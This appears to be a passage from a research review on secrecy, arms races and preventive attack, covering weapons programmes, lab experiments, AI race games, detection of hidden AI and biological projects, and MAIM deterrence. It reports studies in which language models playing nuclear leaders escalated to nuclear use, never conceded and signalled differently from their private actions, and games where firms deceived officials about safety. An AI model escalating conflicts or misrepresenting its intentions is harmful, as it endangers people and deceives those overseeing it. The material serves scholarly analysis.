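Even this flawed comparison requires data on how secretive each state was, which researchers seldom record. Fuhrmann's finding about authoritarian governments may partly substitute for such data. He suggests that these governments alarm others because their institutions are opaque and their leaders face few restraints, but data on regime type cannot separate the two causes. Such data also cannot show a withdrawal from transparency, since a state can expel inspectors without changing its form of government. *The Determinants of Uncertainty in International Relations* (Gartzke and Kaplow, 2021) measures uncertainty more directly, using published estimates of states' military strength. Similar measures for weapons programmes would help, but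 published estimates may not match what governments secretly believe.

The third gap, which Miller identified for sanctions, also applies to force. Suppose 100 governments want a bomb. Twenty of them face a 50% risk that a rival would attack their programme, and the other 80 face a 5% risk. If all 100 went ahead, rivals would attack 14. But if 16 of the 20 governments in the most danger never started, rivals would attack only six of the remaining 84 programmes, or 7%. That low figure would make force look unimportant, even though fear of it had prevented 16 programmes. To correct for this, a researcher would need to know which governments had wanted a bomb and why they gave up the idea.

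### Chemical and biological weapons

Policymakers have long worried that states unable to build nuclear weapons will turn to chemical or biological weapons instead. Horowitz and Narang tested this in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, using new data on which states sought and possessed chemical and biological weapons. They found that states pursuing one of these three kinds of weapon tended to pursue the others too, but that states that acquired nuclear weapons generally became less interested in the other two. The Soviet Union is a large exception, because it expanded its biological programme when it already had thousands of nuclear warheads.

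The result depends on knowing which states had programmes. Poor Toulabi (2021), in *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, calls Horowitz and Narang's dataset a case study in "threat inflation" and offers a new one covering 1946 to 2010. Western governments suspected Libya of having a biological weapons programme for years, but American and British experts who inspected the country after 2003 found that none existed. A dataset based on those suspicions would wrongly list Libya as having had a programme. One compiled in the 1980s might also have missed most of the Soviet programme.

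Biological programmes are too few and too poorly documented for firm estimates of how rivals respond to them. Suppose a researcher had reliable records of ten programmes, and a rival had armed in response to three. The best estimate of the chance of arms racing would be 30%, with a 95% range of about 7% to 65%. If one of those three programmes turned out never to have existed, like Libya's, the estimate from the remaining nine would fall to 22%.

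## Experiments and crisis games

Because real attacks on weapons programmes are rare, researchers also study rivalry through surveys, laboratory games and role-play. They can randomly assign some participants to see a rival's weapons and others not to, which is impossible with historical cases. But the participants are usually students or members of the public, and in some recent games they are AI models.

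### Survey experiments

A survey experiment gives randomly chosen groups of respondents different information or instructions and compares their answers. In *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Kertzer, Brutger and Quek ran matching experiments on the Chinese and American publics. They found signs of security-dilemma thinking in both countries, meaning that people fail to realise how their own side's defensive steps look to the other. According to Kertzer's summary, the pattern was especially pronounced among Chinese respondents.

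The experiments also tested a common remedy, asking people to consider the rival's point of view. This changed respondents' policy preferences, but often towards escalation. Kertzer and his colleagues conclude that the exercise can backfire when people feel that the rival threatens their identity or goals. Imagining how the rival sees the world may make people surer that the rival is hostile.

In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a study for the US Army War College, Abbe (2026) advises officials to look for evidence of what a rival thinks instead of imagining it. This advice is harder to follow when a rival becomes more secretive, because officials lose some of the evidence they could use to check their guesses.

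Other attempts to reduce mistrust have also had little success. Bell and Quek (2025, *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*) surveyed Americans and Chinese in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about things that should make a rival less frightening, namely the difference between defensive and offensive weapons, economic ties, nuclear deterrence, and the fact that each side fears the other. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. However, a sentence in a questionnaire is a much weaker treatment than an actual inspection or trade deal, so the result is better evidence that argument has limits than that openness does.

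In 2015, Kai Quek of the University of Hong Kong and Alastair Iain Johnston asked Chinese respondents about a leader who makes concessions in a territorial dispute. Approval rose if the leader accepted UN mediation or said conflict would harm China's development, but fell if the leader backed down under American military threats. If the same is true of weapons inspections, open threats could make it harder for an accused government to admit inspectors, which is an argument for private protests like the one Britain and the United States made in 1990.

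In another experiment, Quek (2017, *Type II Audience Costs*) finds that a leader who enters a conflict after promising not to fight loses political support, partly because of the inconsistency itself. Patell and Guest doubt that voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, but this result suggests that promises of restraint are somewhat credible. It does not show that the loss of support would be large enough to stop a leader who expected to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

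The public does not decide whether to bomb a nuclear plant, but its answers in experiments are a better guide to how leaders would answer than they might seem. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to both political elites and ordinary people, and found that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups decide. Kertzer and colleagues also found no evidence that results change much when respondents know a scenario is hypothetical, although adding detail to a scenario weakens the effects. Respondents still face no consequences for a wrong answer, and they have no intelligence reports or advisers.

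Advisers may not correct a leader's mistakes. In *Diplomacy by Committee*, Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues (2025) had groups and individuals judge how resolved an adversary was. Groups started with higher estimates than individuals and changed them less after new information. A cabinet that has decided a rival is hiding something may likewise give later evidence too little weight, as David Lake thinks the Bush administration did over Iraq. But the experiment only tested judgements of resolve, and groups may judge evidence about hidden weapons differently.

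None of these surveys varied the certainty of intelligence about a hidden programme to measure its effect on support for sanctions or force. They therefore cannot show how sure people need to be before they support an attack, and the models of preventive attack depend on that threshold.

### Laboratory games about hidden weapons

In a laboratory game, players win or lose real money, so researchers can observe what they do instead of what they say they would do. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019), in *Arms Races and Conflict*, recruited 228 undergraduates at Monash University in Australia and put them in pairs for 13 rounds. In each of the first 12 rounds, a player earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one "rocket" for AU$1. Players could also pay AU$1.50 to strike in any round. (The instructions used neutral words, such as "token" for a rocket.)

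A strike by the player with more rockets wiped out the victim's past lottery earnings, 90% of their future earnings and their ability to strike back. If the two had equal numbers, a strike ruined both, and if the striker had fewer, it ruined only the striker. Rockets earned nothing and strikes cost money, so two players who cared only about money, and trusted that the other did too, would never arm or attack.

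The researchers ran four versions of the game.

| Version | Pairs | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spending on rockets per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal start, rockets visible | 29 | 13 (45%) | AU$7.22 |
| Equal start, rockets hidden | 29 | 3 (10%) | AU$7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead, rockets visible | 30 | 21 (70%) | AU$2.43 |
| As above, with trade between the players | 26 | 7 (27%) | AU$3.27 |

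Hiding the rockets reduced the rate of strikes by 34 percentage points, though with so few pairs the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 56 points. When rockets were visible, 17 pairs became unequal at some stage, and the stronger player struck in 13 of them, usually as soon as they got ahead. Sixteen pairs became unequal when rockets were hidden, but nobody struck in those pairs. The three strikes with hidden rockets were all between equals and ruined both players. One of the players who struck said afterwards that it was a mistake.

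Secrecy did not stop the arms race, however, and average spending was almost the same whether or not players could see each other's rockets. In a questionnaire afterwards, 82% of those who had bought rockets in these two versions said they wanted security, and fewer than 5% said they wanted to attack. The averages may hide a small effect, because early strikes cut short many races in the visible version. Among pairs that stayed peaceful, players spent AU$10.38 each when rockets were visible and AU$7.96 when they were hidden. This comparison is only suggestive, because these pairs selected themselves.

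This result partly supports Baliga and Sjöström's "deterrence by doubt". Uncertainty protected the weaker player, as their model predicts, but it did not clearly replace weapons. The result seems to conflict with Debs and Monteiro's model, in which poor information leads to attacks. The difference comes from what an attacker risks. In Debs and Monteiro's model, a mistaken strike harms the attacker but does not destroy it, whereas in the laboratory, striking a rival who turned out to be equally armed was ruinous. The experiment therefore resembles two nuclear powers more than Israel and Iraq in 1981, when Israel could bomb a reactor without risking its own destruction.

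Small leads were especially dangerous. In the version with a head start and no trade, 15 of the 21 strikes came when the players were half a rocket apart, while seven of the nine peaceful pairs kept a gap of at least one and a half rockets. A player with a narrow lead could lose it in a single round. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, near ties are also dangerous when everyone can see them, but the danger comes from cutting corners on safety.

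Trade reduced strikes from 70% of pairs to 27%. In the version with trade, players could divide AU$7 in each round if they agreed on the shares, and otherwise each received only their own lottery earnings. A strike ended the bargaining for both. By analogy, mutual isolation could make an attack more likely because the attacker would have less to lose. Bell and Quek found that prompting people to think about economic ties did little to reassure them, but their respondents earned nothing from those ties.

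### Private information and costly signals in the laboratory

Other laboratory work suggests that secrecy may matter less than shifts in power. In *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015), Quek tested two standard explanations for war, private information and the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot convincingly promise not to exploit its strength later. The commitment problem sharply increased conflict, and private information made no significant difference when power was shifting.

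If this holds for states, opening a programme to inspection would do little to calm a rival that fears what the programme will make possible. But finding no significant difference does not prove there was none. Private information can also make a power shift seem larger or closer than it is, and an experiment that varies private information and power shifts separately may miss this effect.

Quek's *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016) also tested whether costly signals work. Players randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to pay to signal it, as theory predicts, but the receivers did not give way as the senders expected. By contrast, when Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon surveyed members of Israel's parliament, costly signals did raise their estimates of a state's resolve, by amounts that varied with the politicians' general views on foreign policy. People may believe a signal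 without acting on it. Both studies were about resolve, and a state trying to prove it has no secret programme may find it even harder to be believed.

Quek (2016) found that players were significantly more likely to use a nuclear option when there were more than two of them. Two players mostly left it unused, even though striking first gave some advantage. Most models of secrecy have only two states and may therefore underestimate the danger in regions with several rivals.

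In a survey of conflict experiments, Abbink notes that a laboratory lets researchers change one factor while holding the rest constant, but that the artificial setting may make the results a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. Players in the rocket game took home AU$31.50 on average and did not answer to voters, generals or allies. Abbink and colleagues suggest that leaders with expert advisers might reason their way to peace without arms, but add that even small doubts about the other side's rationality could prevent this. They also left out any gain from conquest to isolate the effect of fear. The game is therefore better evidence that fear alone can produce an arms race than of how often states arm.

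### Role-playing games about advanced AI

*Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop game in which participants play the American and Chinese governments and technology companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop AI powerful enough to transform society. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what the game's three senior facilitators remembered from 43 sessions held between September 2020 and July 2024. An expert in drawing out people's judgements questioned them in a structured way.

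Theft was one of the most common events in the games. Players stole rivals' secret research methods and model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system. Companies usually sided with their own country's government, and often stressed safety to officials while giving it low priority internally. Governments sometimes agreed to slow down and concentrate on safety, but even then trust was difficult and deception was common.

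Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time. In other games one bloc fell behind, and the race often ended with the losing bloc using military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Players thus combined arms racing with pressure, and left the most extreme pressure until late. The facilitators came to think that the best outcomes often required an agreement guaranteeing that both democratic and non-democratic governments would survive and keep their autonomy. Such an agreement is close to what Patell and Guest call restraint.

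The games show that people can reach these outcomes under the rules, but not how likely the outcomes are in reality. The designers built the game around a race, and one of its stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. The facilitators report recurring patterns without counting how many games had each one, and they may remember dramatic endings better than others. They also say that running the games greatly increased their concern about an AI race leading to war. That may be a reasonable response, but they were watching a game that models such a race.

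The short playing time may also distort how people play. The 43 games took almost 200 hours in total, or less than five hours each on average, while the technology in them advanced by years. Players had little time to build trust, and they did not face the consequences of any war they started.

### Language models as national leaders

Some researchers have replaced the human players with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each model played every other model six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

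In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only the player whose action was changed knew it was unintended.

Both sides made nuclear threats or took similar steps in 95% of the games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller ones meant for battlefields, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Full nuclear war occurred in three games. Gemini chose it in one, and in the other two an accident escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

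GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it lost all four of its games against other models, mostly by holding back while its opponents escalated. With a deadline, it won six of eight. In two of these games, Gemini predicted restraint in the final turn because GPT-5.2 had been restrained before, and was then destroyed. Gemini could see GPT-5.2's behaviour in recent turns, but this was a poor guide to what it would do once holding back meant certain defeat.

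Payne sees support in these games for classic theories of nuclear strategy, including Jervis's work on misperception. But the models were trained on text that almost certainly included those theories and discussions of them. Their strategic reasoning may repeat what strategists have written, so the games are weak evidence that the theories describe real leaders.

Some of the results also came from the prompts. Payne reports that the models' reasoning referred to a closing window of opportunity in every game about a rising power. In one of those games, Claude's reasoning cited the scenario's statement that the opportunity might not come again. The instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so it is less surprising that some players treated unpredictability as a strategy. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to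 separate from the rest of the story.

The tournament had no human players for comparison. Payne cites an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) that compared language models with national security experts in a US-China crisis. Payne describes the models in that experiment as significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to the scenario's wording. The willingness of Payne's models to use nuclear weapons is therefore a poor estimate of how human leaders would act. It is more direct evidence about the models, which matters if governments consult them in a crisis.

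### Where the designs agree, and what they leave untested

The clearest shared finding is that fear of falling behind can lead to an attack. Shifting power increased conflict in Quek's laboratory experiment, an unequal start increased strikes in the rocket game, and losing teams turned to force in *Intelligence Rising*. The evidence from AI role-play deserves less weight here because its designers chose a race as the setting. Doubt about a rival's strength had less consistent effects. It made attacks rarer in the rocket game but made no significant difference in Quek's experiment.

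Time pressure also seems to increase aggression. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer found, partly from an experiment that rushed people's decisions, that people tend to favour retaliation and standing firm when they rely on quick intuition, and diplomacy when they think carefully. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive under deadlines, though presumably for different reasons, while Claude escalated about as far with a deadline as without one. A government that thinks a rival's secret programme is about to succeed would face a similar deadline. But attacks can also come early. When rockets were visible and both players started equal, almost half of the strikes came in the second round, as soon as either player could have a lead.

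None of these experiments directly tested withdrawal from transparency. In the rocket game, the researchers hid both players' rockets from the start, so the secrecy revealed nothing about either player's intentions. When a state shuts out inspectors, its rival loses information and also learns that the state chose to close, and that choice might make the rival suspicious. The experiment captures only the loss of information.

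*Experimenting with the Arms Race* (Pilisuk, 1984) has the closest design. It let players request an inspection of the other's weapons, refuse such a request or launch a surprise attack, and examined how they used inspections to communicate their intentions. Refusing an inspection is a choice that the other player can interpret, but it differs from ending access that the other side has come to rely on.

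Researchers could test directly whether choosing secrecy causes suspicion by letting two players see each other's weapons for several rounds and then hiding one player's. In some pairs that player would choose to hide them, in others they would be hidden by lottery, and the rival would know which. The rival could then strike, buy more weapons, stop trading, hide its own weapons or do nothing. If rivals struck more often after a deliberate choice than after a lottery, the difference would measure how much suspicion the choice itself caused, provided the researchers compared players with similar arsenals. The test would need far more pairs than the rocket game had. If rivals struck in 10% of pairs after a lottery and 20% after a deliberate choice, the researchers would need about 200 pairs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

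## Whether a hidden AI or biological programme can be detected

Governments usually have several partial sources of information about a rival's weapons, unlike players in a laboratory game, who either see them or don't. How a government responds depends on what those sources show and how early. A state can't protest against, match or bomb a programme it hasn't noticed. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, slow detection can also keep a race going.

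### Satellite images, heat and power

Large AI data centres are fairly easy to recognise from above. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, lists in its *Methodology* three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling units on or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Images taken over time also show when builders clear the land, put on the roofs and finish work.

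Epoch AI uses the type, size and number of a data centre's cooling units to estimate how much power its computers can use, because that power turns into heat. Product specifications suggest that the true figure could be twice or half the estimate. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure, but it had adjusted its model partly to fit those figures, so the model may be less accurate at a new site. It once mistook the condensers at a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

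Thermal images can show whether a site is running. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images taken by drones, but a government could not openly fly drones over a rival's territory, and thermal images from satellites are usually much coarser. Thermal images also cannot show what the computers are doing.

Power and construction records can provide some of the missing information. American data centres normally need air quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications often list the number of generators, the planned buildings and the owner. In other countries such records may not be online, and a government hiding a project could withhold them. Outsiders can therefore study American sites more easily than Chinese ones.

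Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Much of the rest may be at sites that are too small or obscure to attract attention, rather than deliberately hidden. Some large buildings also lack visible cooling equipment. Amazon's standard design, for example, can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but has no obvious fans outside. Even when a building is well understood, which company uses it is often secret.

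### Measuring Huawei's Horinger site from outside

Outsiders can estimate a data centre's computing capacity from satellite images of its cooling equipment. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI, uses commercial images of the three zones of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. The buildings are nearly identical, but those in the northern zone have few cooling towers and so probably don't hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings elsewhere on the site have enough cooling for about 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

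Cottier and Bye judged that three of the four were already running. Some images showed coloured "ghosts" on the cooling fans, which appear when fans are moving, and another seemed to show water vapour above a tower. *Huawei Horinger*, the site's entry in Epoch AI's directory, also mentions cars parked outside one building.

Cottier and Bye inferred the number of chips from estimates of Huawei's sales, because no image showed the chips themselves. They assumed that a chip goes into use four months after its sale. Their estimate is about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these match the performance of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The H100 is an American chip that analysts use as a common unit.

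The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The top of the range is only about an eighth of that capacity, so an error of this size would not change the conclusion that Horinger is far behind. The same error would matter much more to a government judging whether a rival had crossed a particular threshold, because the top of the range is almost four times the bottom.

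The images also give useful warning. Land clearing began in October 2023 and the first building was running by June 2025, so anyone watching from the start had about 20 months' notice. However, Horinger is an easy test because an official ceremony marked the start of work, Huawei publishes documents about its servers, and a local government announced the completion of one building. A site whose owners wanted to hide it would offer fewer clues. The estimate for Horinger also does not show how much computing China has in total. Cottier and Bye name two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

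### Counting chips

A second approach is to track AI chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer this to searching for secret data centres. Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so there are fewer places to watch. Tracking chips also covers training runs spread across several smaller sites, which a search for giant buildings would miss. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run.

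Chip sales figures put an upper limit on the size of a hidden AI project but don't show where it is. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Horinger accounts for about 11% of them, leaving some 800,000 elsewhere. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China is using its computing power without better information, and calls for a rule requiring suppliers to identify their customers.

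Smuggling makes any count of chips less reliable, and so do chips sold before the counting began. Future chips could report their own location, but Scher and Thiergart point out that someone who extracted a chip's secret key could make it report a false one. Tracking chips after their sale would also require the cooperation of the country that has them, which a government that has withdrawn from transparency is unlikely to offer.

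### Spies, whistleblowers and inspectors

Images and sales figures show what a state owns, but a rival usually needs human sources or intercepted communications to learn what the state intends to do with it. Financial records can also show that someone is renting chips or hiring specialists. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that a state may be able to gather such intelligence without its rival's consent, but that other countries will find it hard to check. That difficulty matters when a government wants allies to support sanctions or an attack, as the United States did over Iraq in 2003.

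Insiders can know things that satellites can't show, as Vladimir Pasechnik's defection from the Soviet biological programme demonstrated. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests offering whistleblowers secure channels, large rewards, and asylum for them and their families. He models the rewards on an American scheme for reporting financial crime, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But an engineer who exposes a secret state project risks far more than a banker who reports fraud, and a government can choose loyal staff and watch them closely. For this reason, Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how effective whistleblowing would be.

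Inspectors can question staff, search files and count machines. Researchers usually record their experiments, so even a small project may leave written evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further than any agreement on AI or biology. Its members can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, although none has ever done so. Lie detectors could supplement interviews, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening staff.

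Baker and colleagues also describe equipment that could check how a declared data centre uses its chips without exposing the owner's secrets. It includes security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between them, and sensors that measure their power use. The more technical options still need substantial research before they could withstand a determined state. Inspectors would also have to search for undeclared data centres.

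### Small research teams

Better methods, like more computing power, improve AI, and research into methods needs much less equipment. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett of the new techniques used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developing about half of these techniques took less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher considers a cluster that small effectively undetectable, and he thinks AI research looks harder to find than past secret weapons programmes. Chips and data centres are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical presence, and the research may need few of either.

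Even a very strict treaty would leave room for hidden AI research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. Half of the techniques in Barnett's analysis needed less than half that amount. The proposal would therefore also restrict dangerous research, and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce this.

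A small team may still become visible later, because it would eventually need many more chips to build a leading system. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some important techniques show their full value only at scale. An intelligence service could also notice if a well-known group of researchers disappeared from public life, since Scher puts the number who matter at only tens of thousands. In 1942, Georgy Flerov correctly inferred a secret atomic bomb programme from missing physics papers. The same inference would be weaker now, because leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret.

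Automation could remove this second clue. If AI systems do most of the research, a state can copy them instead of recruiting scientists. Scher notes that smaller systems may run on ordinary consumer hardware, although governments could monitor AI systems more intrusively than they could monitor people. His comparison with past weapons programmes is a reasoned judgement, and nobody has publicly tested how often an intelligence service would find a hidden team.

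### Why biological programmes leave few signs

A biological programme can be as small as an AI research team, and unlike an AI programme, it doesn't eventually need a large data centre. Living organisms multiply, so a state can keep a small sample and produce more when it wants to. The work fits inside ordinary laboratories and drug or vaccine plants, whose buildings, power use and purchases all have innocent explanations. So although a satellite image can reveal a data centre's capacity, it may reveal almost nothing about a laboratory's.

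The Soviet and Iraqi programmes came to light mainly through an accident, unusually large imports and defectors. A small programme is less likely to produce such clues, and even Biopreparat, a large Soviet programme, hid its scale for years.

Defensive research is also hard to distinguish from weapons work, because scientists who test a vaccine or a mask have to study the threat it must stop. In September 2001 American journalists revealed that their government had secretly tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb and built a small production plant from commercial equipment. The plant, which made only harmless substitutes, was built partly to find out whether outsiders could spot such a place. Officials said the work was defensive, but some arms control specialists thought the bomb breached the Biological Weapons Convention. A foreign inspector who found either project would have had to decide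 whether to believe the officials' explanation.

Even good inspectors would raise many false alarms, because innocent laboratories vastly outnumber guilty ones. Suppose that two of 1,000 laboratories do weapons work, and that inspectors flag 90% of guilty laboratories and 5% of innocent ones. On average, they would flag about 52 laboratories, of which fewer than two would be guilty. Inspectors could narrow the list with repeated visits and other intelligence, but a single suspicious visit would justify asking questions and be too little evidence for an accusation.

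### Combining several weak sources

No single source of intelligence reliably exposes a secret programme, but several together can have a good chance of doing so. Suppose that in any year a government has a 20% chance of finding a secret project through satellite images, 30% through intercepts and 40% through informants. If these chances are independent of each other and from year to year, the probability that all three sources miss the project in a given year is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336. The government therefore has about a 66% chance of finding it within one year and about an 89% chance (1 − 0.336²) within two.

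The calculation is wrong if the same precaution defeats all three sources. Suppose there is a 25% chance that none of them can detect the project, for example because its team is small and loyal, uses few chips and discusses nothing electronically. In the other 75% of cases, the sources work as before.

| Time since the project began | Chance of detection if sources are independent | Chance of detection with the shared blind spot |
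|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 66% | 50% |
| 2 years | 89% | 67% |
| 5 years | More than 99% | 75% |

This fall is partly because the blind spot makes each source less effective on average. If each source detected visible projects often enough to keep its original average, the chance of detection would be 60% after one year and 72% after two. It still could not rise above 75%, however long the government watched.

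A blind spot also makes a lack of evidence less reassuring. Suppose the government initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a project exists, and its sources never raise false alarms. If the sources are independent and find nothing for two years, its estimate should fall to about 10%. With the blind spot, it should fall only to 25%, and it can never go below 20% however long the sources find nothing. A government that would attack at any estimate above 15% would therefore hold off after two years if its sources were independent, but with the blind spot its estimate would never fall far enough for it to do so.

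Baker and colleagues propose six "largely independent" layers of verification for AI: three kinds of technical equipment, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The layers' independence needs testing as much as the layers themselves. If everyone involved in a project keeps quiet, whistleblowing and interviews both fail, and intelligence agencies have no informants. Another source helps most when it would detect projects that the existing ones miss.

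### Deterring AI projects with threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence that depends on this kind of detection. They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival dominate it. If every major power expects this, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

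The threatened actions escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. The threat alone might be enough if it led governments to restrain their own laboratories. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes in the proposal's favour that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down, whereas each side in a race tries to slow only its rival.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such a regime may arise by default, and cites as precedents the sabotage of nuclear programmes in Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea. These cases show that states sabotage programmes they fear. They are weaker evidence that the threat of sabotage deters, since all three governments pursued programmes and North Korea went on to build a bomb. Unlike China or the United States, none of the three could have retaliated with nuclear weapons when its programme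 began.

Under MAIM, a state must recognise a rival's dangerous project in time to stop it, whereas nuclear deterrence lets a state wait until an attack has happened before it retaliates. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that recognising such a project in time is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. A state cannot stop a project it has missed, and if it mistakes an ordinary data centre for one, it may start the conflict that the threat was supposed to prevent. The Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* also questions the assumption that great powers will know when a rival is nearing the critical threshold.

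This condition could be hard to meet. In the numerical version of Debs and Monteiro's model, the suspected state stays unarmed only if the chance of detection is at least 75%. On the table's figures, three independent sources would reach that level for a project that takes two years, but not for one that takes a year. With the shared blind spot, they would fall short in both cases. The model's values are invented, and a larger prize would raise the required chance of detection.

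A state that detects a rival's programme would still need a way to stop it. *Refining MAIM*, by MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence, accepts that states will respond but objects that the proposal's red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor. It also doubts that sabotage could stop a rival's progress. Destroying a data centre does not destroy what researchers have learned there, or copies of a trained system kept elsewhere. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects become well protected against cyberattack and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat, which would make the arrangement dangerously unstable.

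Hendrycks and colleagues call for inspections so that states do not have to rely on espionage alone. Inspections would help with both missed projects and false alarms, but they face the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. Inspectors who locate every important data centre also produce a list of targets for the attacks that rivals threaten under MAIM.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer the critics more broadly in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that capable states would probably threaten to sabotage any project that seemed an imminent threat to their survival, whether or not anyone recommended it, and that the right measures could make the situation more stable. This is a good reply to people who think governments could choose not to make such threats, but a less convincing one to the problem of detection. If states will threaten sabotage anyway, poor information about each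 other's projects becomes more dangerous, and the stabilising measures have to include a reliable way to improve that information.

### Whether preventive war over AI is likely

Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end of expert opinion on the likelihood of preventive conflict over AI, and the political scientist Zachary Burdette and his co-authors at the low end. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that make preventive war more or less likely and applies them to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches human abilities. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

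That conclusion fits the nuclear record, in which states seldom attacked a rival even when it seemed close to building a bomb. But nuclear history may be a poor guide if leaders come to believe that AI would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, since no nuclear programme after 1945 offered that. The two positions are also closer than they seem, because Burdette and his co-authors estimate the risk of war, while the lower rungs of Hendrycks and colleagues' ladder fall well short of it. Covert sabotage could become common without either side starting a war.

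Burdette and his co-authors also find that a preventive attack is relatively more likely to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. In that case, the attacker would be the state that already had AGI, trying to stop others from catching up. It would have to find rival projects that might be smaller than its own and, if their owners expected an attack, better hidden. Its own AI might help with the search, but if the state could not be sure it had found them all, it would have less reason to think an attack would work.

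## Suspicions about biological weapons since 2020

Biological weapons programmes leave few outward signs, so governments that suspect one seldom have much evidence. Since 2020 China, Russia and the United States have each faced accusations based mainly on closed laboratories, withheld data, and research with both civilian and military uses.

### China and the origin of COVID-19

Chinese officials began restricting information within days of the first reports of a new pneumonia in Wuhan. On 3 January 2020 the National Health Commission told laboratories not to publish findings about the disease without approval, and to hand over or destroy their samples. A Shanghai team published the virus's genome anyway on 11 January, and government scientists soon released their own sequences. The Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses, had taken its main database of samples offline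 in September 2019. Its staff later blamed hacking attempts.

In early 2021 an international team convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) spent four weeks in Wuhan, two of them in quarantine. The team asked for the raw records of the 174 earliest known patients, but received mostly summaries. Its joint report with Chinese scientists called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that the possibility needed further investigation. Fourteen governments, including those of the United States, Britain and Japan, complained about delays and missing data. That July Tedros proposed a second phase that would include audits of Wuhan's laboratories, but China refused.

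A new WHO expert group reported in June 2025 that the available evidence favoured an animal origin for Covid-19, but the group could not rule out a laboratory accident. China had still not supplied hundreds of early virus sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or information about work and safety at the city's laboratories.

China withheld evidence that might have supported either a laboratory accident or a natural outbreak as the origin of Covid-19, and its officials had reason to fear blame in both cases. If they would withhold data 90% of the time after an accident and 80% of the time after a natural outbreak, someone who started with even odds should raise the chance of an accident from 50% to only 53% on learning that they had withheld it.

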